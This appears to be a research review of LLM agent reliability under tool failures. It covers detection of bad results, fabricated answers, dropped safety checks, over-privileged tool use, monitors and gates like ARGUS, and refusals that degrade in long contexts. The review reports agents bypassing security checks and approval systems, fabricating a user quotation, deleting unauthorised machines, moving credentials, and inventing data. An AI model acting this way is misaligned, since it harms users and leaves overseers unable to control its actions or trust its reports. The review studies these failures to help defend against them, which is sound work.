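| GLM-4.7 | 72.7% | 43.8% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 71.0% | 61.3% | 0.86 |

The clean scores lie within 7 points of each other, but the scores under faults span 36 points. GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B had the same clean score but scored 15 points apart under faults. DeepSeek-V3 fell from first in clean runs to third under faults, while MiniMax-M2.5 rose from fifth to first. A company choosing between these models on clean scores alone could easily pick one that does much worse when its tools are unreliable.

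Among the four Qwen models, the larger ones kept more of their clean scores. But the 4B model, unlike the 8B model, was trained to reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

But model strength cannot explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2024, and most of the 15 still had ratios near 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released later than many of those models, yet it was one of the five models that lost 35 to 50 points in the harder test by Tian and colleagues. Two of the same 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had success rates of only 63.7% and 64.8% under runtime faults in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

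None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or other models released in autumn 2026, whose scores may fall much less when tools fail. To check this, a developer would have to run the same tasks with and without faults and report how many faults reached the agent and how many of them a retry could fix.

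## Do agents notice and report bad tool results?

Agents notice most error messages but are much worse at noticing wrong results that look normal, so they can finish a task without realizing that a tool has failed. When they do notice such a result, they seldom warn the user.

### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed bad tool results separately from whether they finished the task. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 runs. Another model read one tool call from each run, along with its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model was not told whether the run contained a fault.

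Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded, so some apparent detections were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Suppose an agent complains in a share f of runs whatever the tool returns, and otherwise complains only when it notices a fault. If it complains in a share o of the faulted runs, the share of faults it really notices is

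d = (o − f) / (1 − f).

With f = 0.268, agents detected (d) roughly 88% of error messages and 44% of wrong values, though these are rough estimates.

Agents noticed errors at almost the same rate whatever the kind of error message. They noticed 91.6% of timeouts, 91.2% of missing tools and 91.2% of renamed parameters, although these faults call for different responses. Agents seem to react more to the error message itself than to what a result means.

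Wrong values had little effect on the files and accounts that agents left behind. An agent that only reads a wrong value repeats it in its report and may change nothing else, so a test that checks only the final state of the environment would miss the error.

### Noticing without reporting

Kraishan's six models were a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. The reasoning versions work through a problem at length before replying. On the same tasks and faults, they treated the bad result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Neither version was clearly better at recovering the task.

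The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while DeepSeek's was small enough to be due to chance. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so a model that spotted the fault and changed its plan without comment counted as having missed it. This may explain part of the pattern.

Reasoning does help in experiments that grade the final answer. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced facts in web search results with plausible false ones. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gave the false fact as its answer 75.7% of the time, and the reasoning version did so 57.7% of the time.

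The researchers also made a code tool return wrong numbers, and they read the models' reasoning. When the two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs. That count includes remarks about rounding and formatting, but the reasoning also contained the correct number in 64% to 73% of these runs. The larger model warned the user in 6.9% of these runs, and the smaller one in none.

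Across 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or wrong numbers included a warning. Excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned unusually often, the figure was 1.5%. The models could often have rejected the bad numbers. Six of them adopted 40.2% of the bad outputs when these came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the same outputs were presented as information from the user. The agents could not call the tool when the user supplied the information, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

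### Half the rows, reported as a total

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford graded final answers against known correct ones. Four agents attempted 30 tasks in 2,100 faulted runs. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. If the agent reported that the data were unavailable, or gave no result, the run counted as an honest failure.

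| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

One task was to add up revenue. The tool returned half of the rows and no error, and those rows summed to 32,000. The agent reported 32,000 as the "total revenue across all rows", but the real total was 48,750. The rows were genuine and the arithmetic was right, but the agent wrongly claimed to have all the rows and never checked. A separate query for the row count could have exposed the gap.

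Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial results and 15.3% of runs where they were denied access to a file. When denied access, they failed honestly in 78.1% of runs. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs with partial results.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault took effect, it left the data unchanged, for example because the tool had returned only one row. If all the fabricated answers came from the other 223 runs, where the data were incomplete, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

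### Why partial results mislead agents

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents accept faulty data the first time they see it and build their answers on it, which they call "silent ingestion". This is a simpler explanation than agents inventing answers when they are running out of steps after many failed attempts. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed results, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

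In the same study, agents fabricated answers in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. This comparison is weaker evidence because a partial result never visibly fails, so runs with partial results are mostly in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

A better test changed only what the tool returned, not the task, the tool or the timing of the fault. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% after a partial result to zero after the message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so weak agents may invent answers even when nothing misleads them.

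Incomplete data are less dangerous when nothing in them could pass for an answer. Half a revenue table still yields a believable total, but a response cut off before an account balance contains no balance to report. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's result did not support or gave a false reason for declining. No answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 3.5% were when it reported success and cut off its response before the requested value.

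The rate was far higher, at 45.3%, when the tool reported success but returned a "redacted" placeholder instead of the value. Some of those answers just repeated the placeholder, which a user would probably recognise as useless.

Agents often receive partial results in practice. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a deployed system that shortened tool results longer than 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven had at least one silent fault. Some ignored a misnamed search condition and counted all records, returning totals up to 691 times too large.

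### Do stronger models notice more?

The two main studies tested fairly small or old models, but newer ones cope well with open faults. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected mostly open faults into tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. In one experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case, while the much older GPT-4o mini left some unfinished.

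Agents do much worse when faults are silent. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started agents partway through online-shopping tasks, with one wrong value already in the record of earlier tool calls. For example, the record might say that a user who mostly watches local football is interested in blockchain. The agent could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed and acted on 33.6% of these errors and GPT-5.5 on 28.0%, while eight other models ranged from 20.8% to 26.3%. Opus 4.8 completed 76.5% of tasks when the value was correct, 50.7% when the tool had openly failed and 40.3% when the value was silently wrong.

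Yang and colleagues also gave false search results to four stronger models on 90 questions. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they received it. They switched to the false answer 33% to 40% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

Dip and colleagues asked agents how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In some runs, the catalogue silently gave wrong counts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models, had the highest error rate, reporting a wrong count in 89.4% of these faulted runs. Seven open-weight models averaged 74.0%, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna had rates of 62.3% and 59.0%. Without faults, Sol was the most accurate of the three GPT-5.6 models, with 98.6% correct.

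Some of this variation may come from what an agent can compare a result with. On the search questions, a model with more knowledge is more likely to recognise a false fact, and GPT-5.4 mini adopted fewer false facts than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano (72.0% versus 83.4%). No model knows in advance how many records an invented catalogue contains, so to catch a wrong count the agent has to choose to run another query, and greater knowledge does not ensure that it will.

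To show that the problem shrinks as models become more capable, a developer would have to test successive models on the same tasks with the same silent faults, each detectable with one more tool call. The share of wrong answers given without warning should fall from model to model, while accuracy in fault-free runs stays high. Both measurements are necessary because a model can avoid wrong answers by treating every result as suspect. When Dip and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to check its counts with extra queries, its wrong answers fell to 2.5%, but its accuracy in fault-free runs fell from 98.6% to 29.2%.

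These silent-fault tests did not include any model later than GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra had no failures in OpenAI's test of misleading notifications, which is encouraging, but that test did not include partial results.

### Checking the answer

Kaynar and colleagues tried to prevent fabricated answers with a monitor. After an error appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, reviewed each step and could send corrections. Before the agent submitted its answer, code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool output and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. Claude then checked that the answer addressed the original question. If the answer failed a check, the agent had one chance to revise it. In a separate experiment, the researchers instead told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to invent values.

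| Remedy | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, with only code checking the final answer | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

All three remedies reduced fabrication overall, but only the full monitor helped with partial results, and not by much. In the revenue example, the code would recalculate the total from the rows the agent had received, get 32,000 and accept the answer. The honesty instruction cannot help an agent that treats its data as complete. The model reviewing the steps ran only after an error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial results.

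Telling agents to check each result has also had little effect. When Kraishan gave this instruction to the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, their detection rate for silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A more specific instruction did slightly better. When Yang and colleagues told six models to investigate conflicting results with more tool calls, the models adopted wrong numbers from the code tool 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%, and false search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. When Zhang and colleagues made agents stop and consider whether each result was trustworthy, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks.

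Sethi and colleagues had much more success by making the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, to show whether the tool had returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every result in their test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The instruction also listed obvious signs of failure, such as errors, empty results and unreadable text, none of which appear when a tool returns only half of a revenue table.

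A second model that reads only the same tool output as the agent also has difficulty noticing that the output is bad. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". Reviewing models judged 98% of false answers based on incomplete outputs like this one to be correct. When they were asked the same question and given the missing facts, they rejected all of the false answers.

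### Checking the data

Such facts can come from further queries. Dip and colleagues wrote software that checks each count against two others. For example, the number of human liver samples plus the number of human samples from other organs must equal the total number of human samples. Suppose there are 120 human samples, 30 of them from the liver. If the database ignores the liver condition, it returns 120 instead of 30, and the sum is too high.

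For the seven open-weight models, telling the agent that a count had failed this test lowered the average rate of wrong answers only from 74.0% to 70.1%. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the average fell to 18.2%, although one model still answered wrongly 59% of the time. When the software withheld the failed count and accepted only counts that had passed, the average fell to 1.7%. For the three GPT-5.6 models, withholding failed counts lowered the average from 70.2% to 0.5%.

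The software prevents wrong answers by leaving some questions unanswered. If a quarter of tasks had faults, agents using it would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. The test also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues created after finishing the software, the software reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

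Developers can also state a tool's limits in its output. Jeffries changed the archive tool's message to say that it was showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents, and made similar changes for other capped searches. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented a capped count as the archive's total in 62% of their answers before the changes and in none afterward. Some of the new messages also included instructions for handling the information, so the added facts may not explain all of the improvement. This remedy works only if the tool's developer knows about the limit, and it would not help with a database that silently ignores a misspelled condition.

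## Do agents keep required safety checks after a tool fails?

Noticing that a tool has failed helps only if the agent then responds well. Suppose the scanner in the upload example is down and the agent knows it. The agent can still complete the task safely by finding a way to send the report that protects the private data, or unsafely by sending the report without that protection.

Ma and colleagues point out that an agent can recover safely without repeating the original steps. It can use a second scanner, for example, as long as that scanner reads the current version of the file before the upload. Calling the right tools doesn't guarantee safety, because the order also matters. An agent that edits a file before copying it has a backup of only the edited version, even though it performs the same two operations as an agent that copies the original first. A tester therefore has to check whether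 the protection was in place when the agent took the sensitive action.

| Response to a failed scan | Report sent | Protection kept |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until the scan finishes, then upload | Yes | Yes |
| Scan the same file with another tool, then upload | Yes | Yes |
| Upload without a scan | Yes | No |
| Upload, then scan when the scanner is working again | Yes | No |
| Stop and tell the user | No | Yes |

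A test that counts completed uploads gives the first four responses the same score.

### Protections dropped after a fault

Ma and colleagues wrote twelve tasks, four each on editing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each task required a protection, such as keeping a copy of the original file, scanning a document or validating access to a database. Seven models attempted every task three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The conditions were no injected fault, a fault at a random point, and a fault in the protective service. The researchers scored the runs by inspecting the files, the uploads that arrived and the queries that ran, and ignored the agents' own accounts.

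When the fault hit the protective service, agents dropped a protection afterwards in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally (16.5%). When it fell at random, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6%). Part of this gap comes from how often agents met the fault at all. If e is the share of runs in which the agent meets the fault, and d is the share of those runs in which it then drops a protection, the rate over all runs is

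e × d.

A low rate of losing the protection can mean that the agent handles faults well or that it rarely encounters them. In one condition of a follow-up experiment, Qwen Plus encountered the fault in only 11 of 36 runs but lost the protection in all 11, so its rate was 31% across all runs and 100% across runs with the fault.

An agent that never calls the scanner has e = 0, so it gets a perfect score on this measure. GPT-4.1 mini came close to this behavior. It never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a faulty protective service it had acted without protection from the start, and it completed no task with the protection in place.

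The total share of unprotected runs was 33.5% with no injected fault, 37.2% with random faults and 49.4% with faults in the protective service. The last figure is about 16 points above the first, a larger gap than a developer would be likely to accept, so the fault-free result did not hold when the protective service had faults.

The increase came mainly from three models. The rate of unprotected action rose by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with no clear increase for the other four. When the protective service was faulty, DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs. Across all agents, protections were dropped in 22.2% of these runs for database queries, 17.9% for uploads and 9.5% for file edits.

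### What a completion score conceals

Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped a protection. This is unsurprising, because a broken scanner does not stop the upload tool from working. The finished product does not depend on the failed step, so it contains no trace of the fault.

A later experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which the first three calls to the protective service failed, shows that a high completion score can hide the loss of a required protection. Without any added safeguard, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks but kept the protection in only 19. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36, but only 7 of those with the protection intact. In another 4 runs, it lost the protection and did not finish the task.

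Skipping the check can raise an agent's completion rate, since the agent spends no steps on retries and cannot get stuck waiting for the scanner. A developer who selects or trains agents based on their completion rate under faults could therefore favour those that drop protections. Reporting the share of tasks completed with every protection in place would avoid this.

### Continuing after a failed check

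The wording of a protective service's error message made almost no difference overall to how often agents dropped the protection. Ma and colleagues varied the message in 1,296 runs with four models to test whether agents drop protections because they misunderstand unclear errors. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete check, and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status.

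In some conditions, agents could also consult signed evidence about the check through a tool that verified the signature. This helped DeepSeek Flash, which dropped protections in 6 of 36 runs when the status was unknown and in none when it had the evidence. GPT-4o mini did no better with the evidence (13 of 34 runs) than without it (12 of 36). In 68 runs, agents took the unprotected action even after the verification tool returned a genuine negative answer.

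Timing does not explain the dropped protections. An agent can issue several tool calls at once, so an upload might already be under way when the scan fails, but in all 314 runs with a dropped protection, the model had produced a new response after receiving notice of the failure. It went on to complete the task in 284 of those runs.

These agents had the information that agents lack after a silent fault. Better detection would not have been enough to stop them.

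### More powerful tools after a failure

An agent whose usual tool fails may also switch to one with more authority than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the personnel system, which validates and logs changes. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database, bypassing both the validation and the audit log.

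The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, and a second call works. An agent fails a scenario if it uses a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B failed 64.9%.

GPT-5.2 became more likely to use a powerful tool as errors accumulated. It did so without first trying a standard tool in 5 scenarios, after trying one in 13, and after trying two in 35. Because some runs ended before the agent had tried two standard tools, the risk per decision rose even faster than these counts.

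Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the benchmark with eight models and also ran the three smallest without tool failures as a control. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios in the control and 56.6% when the standard tools returned errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. A test without tool failures would have missed most of this behavior in these two models. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, used a powerful tool in 12.9% of scenarios with or without errors. After an error, it often called a tool that did not exist.

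Parkinson and colleagues also found that the benchmark's measure is lenient. It does not count cases where an agent tries each standard tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. The table gives results for the five larger models when the standard tools return errors.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every standard tool | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed |
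|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used powerful tools least and completed the fewest tasks, so it would rank last on a completion score. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. Stopping there was not ideal, since one more call would have finished the job safely, but a user would probably prefer it to an unnecessary direct write to the employee database.

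A high refusal rate on harmful requests is poor evidence that an agent will stay within modest permissions when its tools fail. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's refusal rate rose from zero to 79.5%, but its failure rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

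Training that targeted the habit directly worked better. Qwen3-8B failed 27.0% of the benchmark's scenarios after training on separate scenarios that rewarded patience with standard tools.

### Cases from real use

Both experiments used simulated or local services and mostly older or smaller models. Developers monitoring their own staff's work have found that leading models sometimes behave the same way with real systems.

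OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two cases in which the model met an obstacle and then did something the user had not authorised. In one, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. In the other, a remote job could not read its files in cloud storage. The model searched the local computer for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

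OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness to complete the task. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort contributes, and it has seen stronger effects when the system prompt emphasises persistence. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, advising agents to retry and look for alternatives raised their capability scores under faults. The same advice could make an agent more likely to get round a check, unless the instructions also state which steps it must not skip.

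Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similar cases. During an outage of the software that approves the agent's commands, a near-final version of the model wrote a script to let it run commands during future outages and saved the method for reuse. In another case, a faulty security check was blocking every command to the version-control system, which stores versions of code. The model reworded a routine command so that the check would not recognise it, but a separate safeguard blocked the attempt.

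A third case looks similar, but no tool had failed. A check required the user's approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user. The model evaded a check that was working as intended, so repairing unreliable tools would not prevent this.

Anthropic found each of these kinds of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. As with OpenAI's replays, the rate could be much higher under rare conditions. If a check malfunctions in one completion in a thousand, each kind of workaround could still occur in nearly 10% of those completions. Anthropic gives no separate rate for completions in which a check malfunctions.

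The newest models may do better. GPT-6 Astra received far fewer serious flags than Sol in OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, but that comparison also averages over tasks with and without a broken check.

### Did the instructions leave the choice open?

These agents arguably broke no clear rule. The instruction "Scan the report before uploading it" does not cover what to do if the scanner is down, and an agent might take it to mean "scan the report if you can". A user with an urgent deadline might even agree with that reading.

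The objection applies most strongly to ToolPrivBench. Under its standard prompt, agents may try alternative tools after a failure and should choose the most appropriate one, with no mention of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues compared this with another prompt from the original benchmark, which instructs agents to use the minimum permissions and to retry, or try tools of the same level, before using anything stronger. With the second prompt, the share of scenarios in which GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool at any point fell from 16.0% to 4.8%, and the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.9% to 2.0%. Both models also completed more tasks, so these drops were not a result of the models giving up.

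Clearer instructions had much less effect on other models. Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 53.5% of scenarios and Kimi K2.5 in 69.1%. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose slightly, from 62.9% to 67.3%, perhaps because it attempted more of the tasks.

Combining the instruction with labels showing each tool's privilege level lowered the rates further, to 39.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, 57.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 51.3% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Labels alone mostly led agents to try the standard tools first and then use a powerful one anyway.

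OpenAI's account of Sol also supports part of the objection. According to OpenAI, the model tends to assume actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. An agent with that tendency would assume it could continue if its instructions didn't cover a broken scanner. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra supports the same point, since attacks on outside targets almost disappeared once the instructions ruled out internet access.

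The objection is weaker against the experiments by Ma and colleagues, whose tasks explicitly stated the required protections. In the 68 runs with a negative verification result, agents learned that the check had failed, and it is hard to see how they could then have read it as optional. However, Ma and colleagues did not test a stronger instruction, such as "if you cannot complete the scan, do not upload the file", which might have prevented many of the losses. The objection does not apply to some of the real cases. For example, permission to delete three named machines does not cover deleting three others.

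The dispute is partly about whether to blame the agent or vague instructions, and the answer affects the remedy, even though an unscanned file is equally exposed either way. A tester could run each faulted task twice, once with the ordinary instructions and once with an explicit rule for what to do when the check is unavailable. If the explicit rule stops agents from dropping the safety requirement, better instructions may be enough, as long as the rule stays in the context when the scaffold summarises earlier work. If agents still drop the requirement, the protection has to come from outside the model.

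### Attaching the requirement to the upload

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy of the second kind, called ARGUS. Normally, the scan is one step in the agent's plan, so an agent that changes the plan can skip it. ARGUS attaches the requirement to the upload itself. The agent can follow any plan, but the software allows the upload only if a valid scan and authorisation exist at that moment.

The company first writes down what must be true before each sensitive action. The software then keeps its own record of which requirements the agent has met. It ties each scan to the exact contents of the file, the destination and the user, so any edit to the file cancels an earlier scan. A failed tool can never remove a requirement, so if the scanner fails after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation stands and the scan is still required.

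An agent can also submit a new plan for approval. The software tests the plan on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would run without its required protection. It checks the requirements again just before the real action, because the file or the authorisation may have changed. The same check applies if the agent switches to a different upload tool.

Ma and colleagues tested this in 864 runs, with four models, the same twelve tasks, and both working and faulty protective services. They compared three arrangements: no added safeguard, a gate that only blocked unprotected actions, and a gate that also told the agent what was missing and how it could still comply. Agents lost a protection in 97 of the 288 runs without a gate and in none of the 576 runs with either version of it.

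A correctly built gate should produce zero losses, so the number of tasks agents still finished when the protective service failed is more informative. The gate that only blocked unprotected actions reduced task completion for some models. With it, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks and DeepSeek Flash 28 of 36. With guidance added, they completed 21 of 33 and 35 of 35, though GPT-4o mini's gain could still be due to chance after accounting for differences between tasks. Qwen Plus gained less from the guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly all of its tasks even when the gate only blocked actions. Without the gate, it finished all 36 tasks but did 17 of them without protection, so the gate made this model safer while barely reducing the number of tasks it finished.

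In one database task, the agent without the gate ran its query after an incomplete access check. The blocking gate stopped the query, and the agent left the task unfinished. With guidance, the agent used an equivalent check and a restricted, read-only view of the data, and finished safely.

The agents had the same tools in all three arrangements, so a safe route always existed, but they often needed help to find it. Guidance and enforced limits seem to have mattered more than plan approval, since agents carried out only 21 approved plans in the whole experiment. In a deployment where the only scanner is down and nothing can replace it, guidance would not help an agent complete the upload safely, and leaving the task unfinished would be the right result.

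The gate checks only the actions that pass through it. If a developer adds an upload tool without connecting it to the gate, an agent looking for another route after a failed scan may find that tool. The company's written requirements must also be complete, because the gate will allow anything they don't mention.

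## Do refusals hold in long contexts and with retrieved documents?

A gate such as ARGUS enforces requirements that a company can write down in advance. Harmful requests are too varied to list this way, so developers rely largely on the model to recognise and decline them. But a model that declines a request in a short chat may accept the same request when its context also contains tool descriptions, a long history or retrieved documents, even if every tool works.

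### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of context length with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) of text to the tasks, or roughly 150,000 English words. They used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come mainly from the added text.

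The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. The table shows the results for increasing numbers of random tokens after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell by about two-thirds | Fell from 80% to 40% |
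| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell sharply after 50,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Rose, then returned to its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stayed low | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

The paper gives two figures for Grok 4 Fast. According to the abstract, its refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes the rate as half its original level, which would be about 40%. The drop is large either way. All four models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

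### Refusal or confusion?

GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful requests much more often as the padding grew, but its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range. This suggests that it was becoming less able to do any task, rather than safer.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let r be the refusal rate and h the average score on the harmful tasks that the agent attempts. If refused tasks score nothing, the overall score on harmful tasks is

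H = (1 − r) × h.

When refusals rise from 5% to 40%, the share of harmful tasks attempted falls from 95% to 60%, which by itself would reduce the average score on harmful tasks to 63% of its original value. That score fell to about a third of its original value, so the average score on the tasks attempted must have fallen to about 0.33 / 0.63, or 53%, of its own. This is close to the halving of scores on harmless tasks. Lost ability therefore explains at least as much of the drop in harmful scores as the extra refusals do. The estimate is approximate because an agent that refuses partway through a task can still earn some credit.

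Even the extra refusals may have little to do with safety. An agent that cannot find its task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, which a grader could count as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals were triggered by something other than safety training. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000 but performed even worse, which is hard to explain if length had simply made it more cautious.

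Grok 4 Fast instead refused less often, but it also lost the ability to complete harmless tasks, so the missing refusals did not lead to more completed harm. The danger arises when a context is long enough to weaken refusals but short enough that the agent stays competent. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, where it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks. If a newer model stays competent at 200,000 tokens, weaker refusals could do damage across a much wider range of context lengths.

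For this reason, testers should report completion of harmful tasks alongside the refusal rate, at several context lengths. They should also report scores and refusals on harmless tasks, to show whether the agent is refusing harmful tasks specifically or failing at tasks in general. Grok 4 Fast, for example, also refused some harmless tasks.

The refusal rate also does not measure when the agent refused. In a small share of refusals, the agent called at least one tool, such as a search, before declining. This share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent asked to publish a colleague's medical file might therefore open and copy the file before declining to post it, and still count as having refused.

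The position and type of the added text matter as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost their ability on harmful tasks more slowly when the random tokens came before the task. In an ordinary agent run, tool results come after the user's request, which is the order that reduced ability faster. But real tool results are rarely random tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano performed better with fiction and Wikipedia articles than with random tokens. It performed worst with descriptions of other tasks. The researchers did not test code or tool logs, which fill much of a real agent's context.

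### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

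That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in these conversations, but did not specify whether this figure applies to each reply or to a whole conversation. If each reply were 95% reliable and failures were independent, about 40% of conversations with ten risky requests would include at least one bad reply.

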